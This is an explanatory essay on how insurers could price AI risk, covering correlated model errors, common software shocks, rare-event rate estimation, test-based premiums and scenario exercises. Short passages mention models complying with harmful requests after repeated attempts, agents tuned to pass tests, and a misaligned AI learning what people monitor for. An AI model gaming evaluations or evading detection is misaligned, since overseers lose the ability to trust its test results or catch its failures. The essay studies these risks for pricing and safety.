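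Experiments suggest that using different AI models often doesn't prevent firms from being exposed to the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

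If two models each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, so a firm that uses the second model to check the first catches 45% of the errors instead of 90%. An insurer that treats clients of different providers as independent may therefore be overestimating how diversified it is. But the experiments measured answers to test questions, using models that are now more than a year old. The same wrong answer from several models would cause losses at many firms only if those firms asked similar questions and acted on the replies.

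### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike can calibrate

Insurers can learn about common shocks from two failures of ordinary software. In June 2017, hackers used an update to Ukrainian accounting software to release malware called NotPetya, which then spread by itself through company networks around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

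Trout and colleagues cite a study by the monitoring firm Parametrix that put the Fortune 500's direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion. Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of these companies, so the average loss was roughly $43 million per affected company. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses. A common-shock model needs these inputs for severity, and the last row of the first table uses the same share of companies, a quarter.

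The same data are much less useful for other inputs. Two events with different causes aren't enough to establish how often such failures happen, and we can't tell from an outage how long a subtler failure would last. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that their computers had stopped, and the company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half. But if an AI model starts giving slightly wrong medical or legal advice, firms may rely on it for months before anyone notices, and the lawsuits could take years.

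NotPetya also shows a problem with records of individual losses. It hit both Merck and FedEx, whose losses were among the extreme incidents in the previous section. An analyst who counts these losses as separate draws from a heavy-tailed distribution can reasonably estimate how much one company can lose, but misses that both came from the same event. For an insurer that covered both companies, the shared cause matters more than the exact tail index.

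### Why the premium becomes unaffordable

Leung and colleagues apply their six insurability criteria to a failure at a foundation model provider. The risk largely meets two of them, because the failure is random and clients, who don't control the provider, can't make it more likely by being careless. It partly meets a third, because insurers can use providers' published incident reports to help assess its probability. It fails the other three. Losses aren't independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit because the number of users keeps growing, and an adequate premium would be more than clients are willing to pay.

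The premium is so high because the insurer needs enough capital to pay all 1,000 firms at once. To survive the shared failure, it needs $990 million beyond the $10 million in expected annual claims. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, the capital adds about $79,000 to each firm's premium, on top of $10,000 for expected claims. Few firms would pay $89,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses were independent, $9 million of extra capital would meet the EU standard and add only $720 to each premium.

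The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, has assessed generative AI more broadly, against nine criteria. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that AI failed three of them outright. Two of the three were maximum possible loss and information asymmetry (clients know far more than insurers about how they use AI). CSIS considers the asymmetry the most fundamental problem because solving it would make the others easier to fix. This seems doubtful for shared failures, since an insurer with perfect knowledge of its 1,000 clients would still owe $1 billion in the bad year, although it could have avoided signing so many clients that use the same provider.

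### Exclusions and low limits

Insurers have mostly responded by refusing to cover the risk or covering very little of it. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Other exclusions are narrower and apply only to large outages at model providers. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offers to cover losses that one provider's failure causes across many insured firms.

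In the example, a narrow exclusion solves the insurer's problem by removing the shared 0.2 points. The fair premium falls from $10,000 to $8,000, and the remaining losses are independent. But the firms then have no cover when they all fail together and are least able to help each other. To apply the exclusion, the insurer also has to prove that the provider caused a loss, which Trout and colleagues say is impossible without suitable logs.

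Exclusions can fail in court as well. After NotPetya, Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. When many policies use the same wording, a ruling like this can expose all their insurers at once to a risk they thought they had excluded.

Policies that do cover AI explicitly have low limits, which CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per client. These limits protect an insurer from a very large loss at one client, but much less from a loss shared by many. If the insurer in the example halved its limit to $500,000, the bad year would still cost $500 million. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, found a similar effect in simulated frost insurance for three regions. Capped payouts shielded the insurer from the rarest losses until the regions began to reach their extremes together, when the combined payouts returned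 much of the risk to the insurer. A limit on the total paid for one event would protect the insurer better, but if that limit were $50 million, each of the 1,000 firms would get $50,000 towards a $1 million loss.

Insurers can't expect to recover much from the provider either. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that pays $20,000 a year and loses $1 million could recover at most 2% of its loss. Providers promise to cover some copyright claims, but not most other kinds of harm.

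Leung and colleagues expect firms to diversify their providers first and groups of similar firms to form mutual insurers next. They expect reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees to come later, if at all. If all of a mutual insurer's members used one model, they could all make claims at once, as could the customers of any other insurer in that position.

### Can existing catastrophe methods cope?

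Insurers already model events that hit thousands of clients at once. Assa describes the standard catastrophe model as four blocks: the hazard, the exposed property, its vulnerability to damage, and the financial terms of the policies. For an AI provider, the hazard would be the provider's failure, and the exposed property would be the firms that use its model. Vulnerability would be the share of those firms that lose money and how much they lose, and the financial terms would be the limits and exclusions in their insurance policies. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, and that mapping firms' dependence on AI providers would be directly analogous to that work.

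Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits blunt but effective, and want insurers to move beyond them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market, but their argument is strong for outages. An outage has a start, a duration and a list of affected customers, and an insurer can reuse much of a cloud outage model by changing the inputs.

Leung and colleagues object that a hurricane has a physical cause outside the insured firms and a measurable strength, while a model that starts making mistakes on certain prompts has no obvious scale of severity. Without one, analysts can't easily relate the size of a failure to the damage it causes, the way they can relate wind speed to roof damage. Existing methods can still add up the claims once someone has specified the failure, how many firms it hits and what each one loses, but they can't provide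 those inputs for errors that nobody notices or for agents that interact in new ways.

Leung and colleagues say it would count against their view if a serious failure at an AI provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage was roughly such a case for ordinary software. But insurance covered only a small part of its large losses, so it was a mild test of what would happen if insurers had promised to pay for most of the damage.

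## Estimating a changing rate from few or no past events

NotPetya and CrowdStrike give insurers a rough idea of how much a shared software failure costs, but insurers also need to know how often AI providers will cause one. Suppose no failure at an AI provider has cost insurers $1 billion or more in the past four years. Dividing zero events by four years gives a rate of zero, which insurers can't use to set a premium. Three standard methods instead give an annual probability of 17%, an annual probability of 10%, and a rate of 0.75 events a year.

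### Four years without an event

Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without, so the chance of an event next year is

(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every annual probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, puts more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%. Using it amounts to adding half a year with an event and half a year without one to the record, which gives 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%.

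The third method finds the highest rate at which four years without an event would not be surprising. If events follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in four years is e^(−4λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 0.75, so 0.75 events a year is the 95% upper bound. At that rate, the chance of at least one event next year would be 53%.

| Years without an event | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound, events a year |
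|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.07 |

The upper bound is much higher because it is a value the true rate probably doesn't exceed, while the other two figures are averages over all the rates that might be true. If an insurer starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then after four years without an event its average rate is 0.25 a year and its 95th percentile is 0.75. It could correctly quote either number from the same analysis. The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ only because they add different amounts of imaginary data, and four years of real data are too little to outweigh it.

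Before any data arrive, both rules give a 50% chance of an event each year, which is a strange starting point for a catastrophe. Suppose an analyst instead starts with an estimate of 1% a year, held about as firmly as if they had seen one event in a century. Four years without an event lower the estimate to 1 in 104, or 0.96%. Such a four-year record would occur 96% of the time if the true rate were 1% a year and 99.6% of the time if it were 0.1%, so it hardly helps to choose between these rates.

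### When exposure doubles every year

The analyst should count exposure, meaning how much people use AI, instead of counting years. Researchers have worked on AI for about seventy years, and seventy years without a catastrophe would bring Laplace's estimate down to 1.4%. But for most of that time hardly any firms relied on AI, so those years provide almost no evidence about today.

Suppose exposure doubles every year, so that the four past years had 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 in total, and next year will have 16. The upper bound for the past 15 units is 3.0 events, or 0.2 per unit, so the upper bound for next year is 3.2 events.

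| Estimate for next year | Constant exposure | Exposure doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event, if all rates were equally likely beforehand | 20% | 52% |
| Chance of an event, Jeffreys prior for a rate | 11% | 30% |
| 95% upper bound on the expected number of events | 0.75 | 3.2 |

(The first column differs slightly from 17% and 10% because these versions allow more than one event in a year.)

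While exposure keeps doubling each year, a record with no events is no reassurance about the year ahead. After ten years without an event, past exposure totals 1,023 units and next year's is 1,024, so the upper bound for next year is still about three events. The bound will fall much further only if growth slows.

These figures assume that the risk per unit of use stays the same. In the general model, it can change too:

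λ(t) = E(t) × r(t)

The event rate λ(t) is E(t)r(t), where E(t) is exposure at time t and r(t) is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. The expected number of events in a period is the integral of λ(t) over that period, and the chance of none is e raised to the negative of that number. With exposure still doubling, the four years without an event are compatible with very different upper bounds on the expected number of events in the fifth, depending on the trend in r(t).

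| Yearly change in risk per use | Yearly change in the event rate | Upper bound for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by three-quarters | Halves | 0.10 |
| Falls by half | No change | 0.75 |
| No change | Doubles | 3.2 |
| Rises by half | Triples | 6.1 |

An empty record can't show which row is right, so the analyst has to learn the trend from something other than catastrophes.

Delays in discovering losses weaken the record further. Allianz's *AI Risk* notes that losses have historically lagged behind adoption, then developed quickly. If a loss takes two years to discover, the insurer can only be sure that nothing happened in the first two years, which account for three of the 15 units of exposure. Next year's upper bound then rises from 3.2 events to 16.

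### Rising incident counts

Smaller AI incidents are common enough to count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's summary of a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. The count grew by 72% in 2024 and by 48% in 2025. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the count by 3.7 and the higher one by 11.

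Eling warns against reading these rates as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect adoption, reporting habits and changes in what each database covers. The count is a product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

The share of AI incidents that get reported could rise or fall. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from a crowdsourced database, according to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025). Journalists and volunteers look harder for incidents when AI is in the news. Once people get used to AI, a chatbot's mistake may no longer be worth an article.

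Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related insurance claims worth millions of euros, but AI wouldn't yet rank among its top 20 causes of commercial losses. The ranking is weak evidence of a low rate because insurers may not record AI's role in a loss.

### An index of incidents per use

Safety researchers measure road deaths per mile driven, which separates the danger of driving from the amount of driving. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar rate for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models and the products built on them. They divided an index of incidents by an index of use for 2023 to 2025.

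The incident index averages four series: public incident reports, lawsuits, a group of OpenAI disclosures about harmful content, and a similar group from Anthropic that includes banned accounts. Each series is scaled to its own 2023 value where one exists. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice because the other series mostly measure consumer use.

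By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio leaving out each data series in turn, then each pair. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both public reports and lawsuits, so its incident index depended on company disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

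This robustness is limited because all the series could share a bias. Trout and colleagues suspect that public reports miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer. Company disclosures depend on how hard each company looks for violations, and they include harms that the company prevented. The number of lawsuits depends partly on lawyers' interest in the subject. Newer models process much more text to answer the same question, so usage measured by text processed can grow even if people don't use AI for more tasks.

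The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden part of a larger fall. Because three annual values can't establish a trend, Trout and colleagues claim only that use is growing much faster than incidents.

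MIT's counts illustrate how much depends on reporting. They grew 2.5-fold while the usage index grew 19-fold, so reported incidents per use fell by a factor of 7.6. If people reported the same share throughout, AI became 7.6 times safer per use. If the share they reported fell to a quarter of what it was, AI became only 1.9 times safer. (This is rough, because the two measures may not cover the same AI systems.)

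Even if the 80% fall is real, total incidents nearly quadrupled, and an insurer pays for the total. A firm that moves an agent from a trial to full production can multiply its use without hiring anyone, so a premium based on staff numbers would not reflect the change. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend tying premiums partly to use.

An analyst could put the index's growth rates into the model with four event-free years. Usage growth alone would raise next year's upper bound to about ten events, and including the fall in incidents per use would lower it to about three. But banned accounts and invented legal citations may decline for reasons that don't affect the chance of a billion-dollar failure. The index also counts minor and severe incidents equally, so it can't show whether the worst losses are growing.

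### What could change the rate

A more capable agent usually makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but firms respond by giving it harder tasks and checking it less. Suppose employees used to approve an agent's payments and caught 90% of its errors. If the agent's error rate then halves and the firm stops checking, five times as many errors cause losses. In data that Eling analysed, physical harm was more than twice as common with unsupervised systems as with fully supervised ones, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Supervision may not explain the difference, since firms may supervise AI less in some industries than in others.

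Better AI helps both attackers and defenders. A model that can find unknown software flaws helps criminals break in, but it also helps software companies fix them first. Anthropic initially restricted access to its Mythos model to give defenders that head start. The number of attacks could therefore rise after one model's release and fall after another's, even if the two models were equally capable.

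A serious accident can lower the rate of later ones. After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and serious incidents declined sharply. Trout and colleagues also describe a programme in which insurers and anaesthetists studied past malpractice claims to find safer practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. If AI developers immediately cut failures per use by the same factor of ten but use kept doubling yearly, the number of failures per year would return to its old level in about three years and four months.

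Rules adopted after an accident can also create new risks. If regulators made every firm install the same monitoring tool, small failures might become rarer, but one faulty update could stop thousands of firms. The CrowdStrike outage came from software that firms had installed for protection. If regulators also required firms to report every incident, the number of recorded incidents would rise even if the danger had fallen.

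People who directly forecast AI catastrophes face the same uncertainty, which is why the experts' median probability that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 was over twelve times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

### Giving old data less weight

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a small amount of relevant data with a larger amount of less relevant data, called credibility weighting:

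estimate = Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of new observations. The constant k is larger when results vary a lot by chance, and smaller when true rates differ a lot between groups or years. Suppose 1% of firms made a claim each year before they used AI agents, and last year 30 out of 1,000 firms with agents did. If k is 2,000, the weight on the new data, Z, is 1,000/(1,000 + 2,000), or one-third. The estimate is then one-third of 3% plus two-thirds of 1%, or about 1.7%.

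This method works well if the analyst knows roughly how far rates tend to move. If AI is changing the rate faster than rates changed in the old data, k will be too large and the estimate will stay too close to 1%. For catastrophes, the method mostly returns the analyst's starting assumption. In the earlier example, four years with no events had a weight of 4 ÷ 104, or about 4%.

Another remedy is to give old data less weight. Each year, a Bayesian analyst can multiply the weight of all past evidence by a fixed factor below one before adding the new year's results. Suppose an insurer with the same clients throughout had 2, 4, 8 and 16 claims in the past four years. The plain average is 7.5. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the average is 11.3. But if claims keep doubling, there will be 32 next year, and no weighted average of past years can exceed 16. To forecast that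 growth, the analyst has to model the trend and decide how long it will last.

Discounting older years also discards evidence about rare events. With the same weights, four years without an event count as only 1.9 years, so the upper bound rises from 0.75 to 1.6 events a year. The higher bound is justified because the older years are now weak evidence about the current rate. But a catastrophe from ten years ago would get about a five-hundredth of the weight of one from last year, even though it might be the only one on record.

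Trout and colleagues estimate that developers of AI agents take about eight months to build a system, release it and learn from its use, compared with ten years for cars. An insurer that halved the weight of its data every eight months would give two-year-old claims an eighth of their original weight. According to CSIS, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. If an AI insurer waited that long, it would have plenty of claims, but nearly all of them would be about systems that no longer existed.

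### Test scores in place of claims

Insurers can also test the current system. Trout and colleagues propose calculating a premium by multiplying the average cost of a failure, the probability of failure per use and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the client's industry and the chance of shared failures, and adds a profit margin. Insurers can estimate the probability from realistic performance tests. Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to break the system, can help them estimate how costly a failure could be.

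Suppose an agent fails two of 1,000 realistic tests, performs 50,000 tasks a year and costs its owner $500 per failure. The expected loss is

0.002 × 50,000 × $500 = $50,000 a year

With only two failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $6,000 to $180,000. Even if the agent had passed every test, the insurer couldn't have ruled out an expected loss of about $75,000. When failures are this common, the insurer can narrow the range by running more tests, which is much faster than waiting for claims.

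Tests can also distinguish clients that an industry average would treat alike. Trout and colleagues report that when researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability, the results varied dramatically, apparently because the companies had different safeguards. Even two firms that build agents on the same model can have very different risks.

The method fails when the tests don't resemble real use. A model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth attempt, which a short test would miss. A client whose discount depends on the score has a reason to tune its agent to the test. The score also goes out of date when the client changes the model or gives the agent new permissions, so some standards require fresh tests every quarter. And a test of one client's agent doesn't show how many other clients' agents would fail at the same time.

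### From a thousand test queries to a hundred thousand

Even thorough tests involve far fewer queries than real use, which can reach billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a test. A query that usually gets a safe answer may have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Their method relies on this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by repeating the query many times or by calculating it from the model's internal probabilities.

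Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Using extreme value theory, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k × ln n

They estimate the constants c and k by fitting a straight line to the ten most dangerous test queries, then extend the line. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from tests and the other two are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds.

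| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The highest chance of a harmful answer that the developer has seen for any query is 1 in 10,000, but it should expect one of the first 100,000 users' queries to have a 1 in 60 chance. Small measurement errors grow with extrapolation. If the second measurement had been 1 in 20,000, the last forecast would have been 1 in 160.

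Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of tests, 72% were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method was still better than fitting a lognormal curve to all the queries, and it underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal.

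They also forecast the chance that at least one answer is harmful when each query is answered once. That chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces a harmful answer. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation, because the line is straight on a logarithmic scale. That seems optimistic, since a trend can hold across three powers of ten and bend over the next three.

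The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers learn from failed attempts or when people begin using a model for new purposes, which are among the main reasons the rate changes. They suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously after release, which would let a developer refit the line as behaviour changed. An insurer would still have to estimate how often a harmful answer leads to a loss and how large the loss would be.

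### Choosing what to count

Before calculating a rate, analysts have to choose a reference class, the set of past events that resemble the future one. Suppose an insurer wants the chance that one of the three largest AI providers causes at least $5 billion of damage next year, insured or not. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both passed that threshold, and the insurer could use them in two ways.

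One option is to divide the number of events by the number of years. If we count only these two events, the rate for the ten years from 2017 to 2026 is 0.2 a year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one next year. This estimate is reasonable if AI providers now add about as much risk as all other shared software does.

The insurer could also count suppliers. If about 20 software companies (an invented figure) were important enough to cause such a failure throughout the decade, their record covers 200 supplier-years. Two events then give a rate of 1% per supplier per year, and three AI providers with that rate have a 3% chance of causing at least one event in a given year. This is reasonable if an AI provider is about as likely to cause such a failure as a typical large software company.

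Both calculations are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of six. Small choices within each also change the results. The ten-year period starts in 2017 and includes NotPetya. Starting it just after NotPetya would leave one event in about nine years, or a chance of roughly 10%. The second estimate also counts NotPetya, but the accounting software company whose update released it probably wouldn't appear on a list of the 20 most important suppliers. Excluding NotPetya lowers that estimate to 1.5%. The disagreement is about how AI providers compare with other companies, so more data on the same two disasters wouldn't settle it.

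*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is never one correct reference class, and that analysts ultimately choose by intuition. This matters more for some events than others. The essay suggests that estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. For political events, the choice is much wider. The essay quotes the forecaster Philip Tetlock on the possibility that Greece would leave the euro, which in 2015 had no exact precedent. Analysts could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced currency conversions.

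The essay puts human extinction from AI beyond the far end of this range. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts, even though nobody has recorded one that threatened humanity, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between an asteroid's energy and its frequency. No comparable relation lets anyone use the rate of a chatbot's everyday errors to estimate the rate of AI catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity.

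This objection is much weaker for insured losses in the billions, because past software outages are relevant evidence, even if estimates of the rate still differ by a factor of six.

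## Putting prices on catastrophes that have not happened

An insurer worried about an event unlike any in the past can describe an imaginary one in detail and estimate what it would cost. American insurers do this every year for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers and reinsurers pulled back from covering terrorism, and some observers feared that this would affect bank lending. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares the largest losses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress intended the program as a temporary way to give insurers time to collect data and build capacity. The original law set it to expire at the end of 2005, but it is still running.

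### The terrorism data call

The US Treasury collects information from insurers through an annual "data call". *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, begins with a scenario the Treasury wrote for the 2024 round. In it, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specifies the coordinates, the amount of caesium, the wind and how far the contamination spreads (about 10 kilometres). It asks each insurer how much it would lose from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

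An insurer can answer because it knows which buildings and workers it covers in the area. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) also asks how much property and payroll each insurer covers in 26 metropolitan areas and which postcodes have the largest concentrations.

Insurers then work out who would pay. Suppose an insurer would lose $400 million in the scenario and collected $500 million in eligible premiums the year before. Under the 2025 terms in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the insurer's deductible is 20% of those premiums, or $100 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $300 million, which leaves the insurer with a loss of $160 million. The government pays nothing unless the whole industry's insured losses exceed $200 million, and the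 programme covers at most $100 billion a year.

All the insurers estimate their losses from the same event, so the Treasury can add up the estimates to get the total for the market. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion, more than twice the programme's annual cap.

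In the data call's scenario questions, the Treasury asks insurers how large the loss would be, but not how likely it is. An insurer could answer perfectly and still not know what to charge, because the price also depends on the probability. A $240 billion attack costs an average of $240 million a year if it happens once in a thousand years, but only $240,000 a year if it happens once in a million years.

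Every data call has a new scenario (Federal Register, 2026). In this year's scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the cloud service is back within a week.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. They argue that much of what insurers know about damage carries over, since a cyberattack does the same kinds of damage whether or not the attackers used AI. This argument is good for attacks and outages but weaker for an AI model that gives slightly wrong advice for months, because insurers have no comparable event. A first AI data call might mainly show that insurers lack records of which clients depend on which AI provider. That would still be worth the cost, which is only $4 million to $7 million a year for the terrorism programme's data call.

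### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the missing probability as well. In the process they call "dark speculation", one organisation writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The organisation adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes both, and writes another scenario.

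The paper divides catastrophes into three classes: observed, imagined and unimagined. Imagined catastrophes haven't happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for an underwriter to assess. Unimagined catastrophes are those that "God alone knows", and each new scenario moves one of them into the imagined class. An analyst who uses only history risks treating the worst event on record as the worst possible, a mistake that Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

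The estimator adds the expected losses from the observed and imagined classes, using the same frequency-times-severity formula as the models of data breaches. Suppose observed AI failures happen 0.2 times a year and cost $10 billion on average. Underwriters have also read a scenario in which a failure costs $500 billion, and they give it a 0.2% chance per year. The expected loss is

0.2 × $10 billion + 0.002 × $500 billion = $3 billion a year

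An analyst who relies on history may still give some casual thought to other dangers. If the analyst allows for a quarter of the imagined risk, their estimate is $2.25 billion. The paper calls the missing $750 million the analyst's "bias".

But this bias is only the difference between two estimates. If the true chance of the $500 billion failure is 0.02%, the correct total is $2.1 billion. The history-based estimate is then $150 million too high, and the estimate from dark speculation is $900 million too high.

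Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation improves on none, as long as it produces new scenarios. That can't be true in general. An analyst who ignores a scenario completely underestimates the total by that scenario's true expected loss. Including it therefore reduces the error only if the underwriters' estimate is less than twice the true value, and people often misjudge small probabilities by much more than that. (An insurer that fears underestimates more than overestimates could tolerate larger errors.)

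The main comparison avoids this problem by assuming that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. It also assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate, and that the analyst without scenarios can't estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters do. The paper acknowledges that real catastrophes may trigger one another, and separately considers underwriters who are too anxious. It doesn't test the process on real underwriters.

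Combining the scenarios is also a problem, because the paper's formula for imagined losses adds the results of successive rounds, while its formula for the bias divides by the number of rounds. Estimates of the same attack should be averaged, but the expected losses from two different attacks should be added, since either could happen. Averaging ten different scenarios in one category would make the estimate ten times too low. Adding them would make it too high if several described the same danger.

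The scenarios may be more useful than the totals. Carpenter and colleagues describe one in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, then look for points where someone could intervene, such as when the terrorist questions the AI system or tries to get into a laboratory. Finding such a point is useful even if the underwriters' probability is wrong by a factor of ten. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, because publishing them could give attackers ideas or show a misaligned AI system what people are prepared to detect.

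### Whether detail makes a catastrophe seem likelier

A detailed scenario should get a lower probability than a vague one. A radioactive bomb in Atlanta is less likely than one in any American city, and a bomb at one particular corner at 11 a.m. is even less likely. But people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. An explanation of how a disaster could happen makes it easier to imagine, even though each added detail is another thing that has to be true.

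The terrorism data call avoids this problem because insurers have to assume that the attack happens. They need a detailed scenario because they can't estimate the damage without knowing where the bomb goes off. The same detail causes trouble when underwriters also have to estimate the probability, because the chance of a bomb at that exact place and time is practically zero and useless to them. They have to estimate the chance of a wider class of attacks that the scenario represents, and if nobody defines that class, each underwriter may choose a different one.

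Carpenter and colleagues expect that having different people write and underwrite the scenarios will limit exaggeration, because underwriters can read a story sceptically and give it a low probability. This seems sensible, as people who have spent weeks on a scenario may become attached to it, but a vivid story may sway the underwriters too. The paper's mathematics for exaggerated scenarios assumes that underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined catastrophe gets larger, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The later essay also argues that the discipline of underwriting would prevent catastrophising. The terrorism programme can't provide evidence for this, since insurers don't have to estimate the likelihood of the attack when they answer its scenario questions.

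An organiser could test whether detail inflates probability estimates by giving half the underwriters a full scenario and the other half one sentence describing the wider class of events. If the full scenario got the higher probability, its detail would be distorting the answers. The organiser could also ask for the probability of the wider class first and show the scenario only when the underwriters estimate the damage.

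### What nuclear insurers had to price

Nuclear power is the usual example of insurers successfully pricing a technology with hardly any loss record. Their early estimate was about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (see the first section). If every serious incident used up a $100 million policy, expected claims would be $250,000 per reactor per year at that rate, and $5,000 at the government's figure of one per 20,000 reactor-years.

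The insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude, but a price needs to be more accurate than that. If the true rate was one in 1,200, an insurer that charged $250,000 was charging three times too much. The finding also concerns how often incidents happened, so it isn't evidence that anyone correctly estimated the cost of the worst possible accident.

Insurers didn't need to estimate the full cost of a nuclear disaster, because the law limited what they had to pay. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover under the American Price-Anderson Act: insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the third layer. An insurer in the first layer pays the same for a $1 billion accident as for a $100 billion one, so it needs to know little about the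 most extreme accidents. Electric utilities refused to build nuclear plants until insurance limited their potential losses.

Insurance law also reduced uncertainty about who would be liable. Legislators can make one party, such as the plant's operator, responsible for a whole class of harm, so victims don't have to sue every supplier. Insurers can then concentrate on how likely an accident is instead of guessing how courts will divide the blame.

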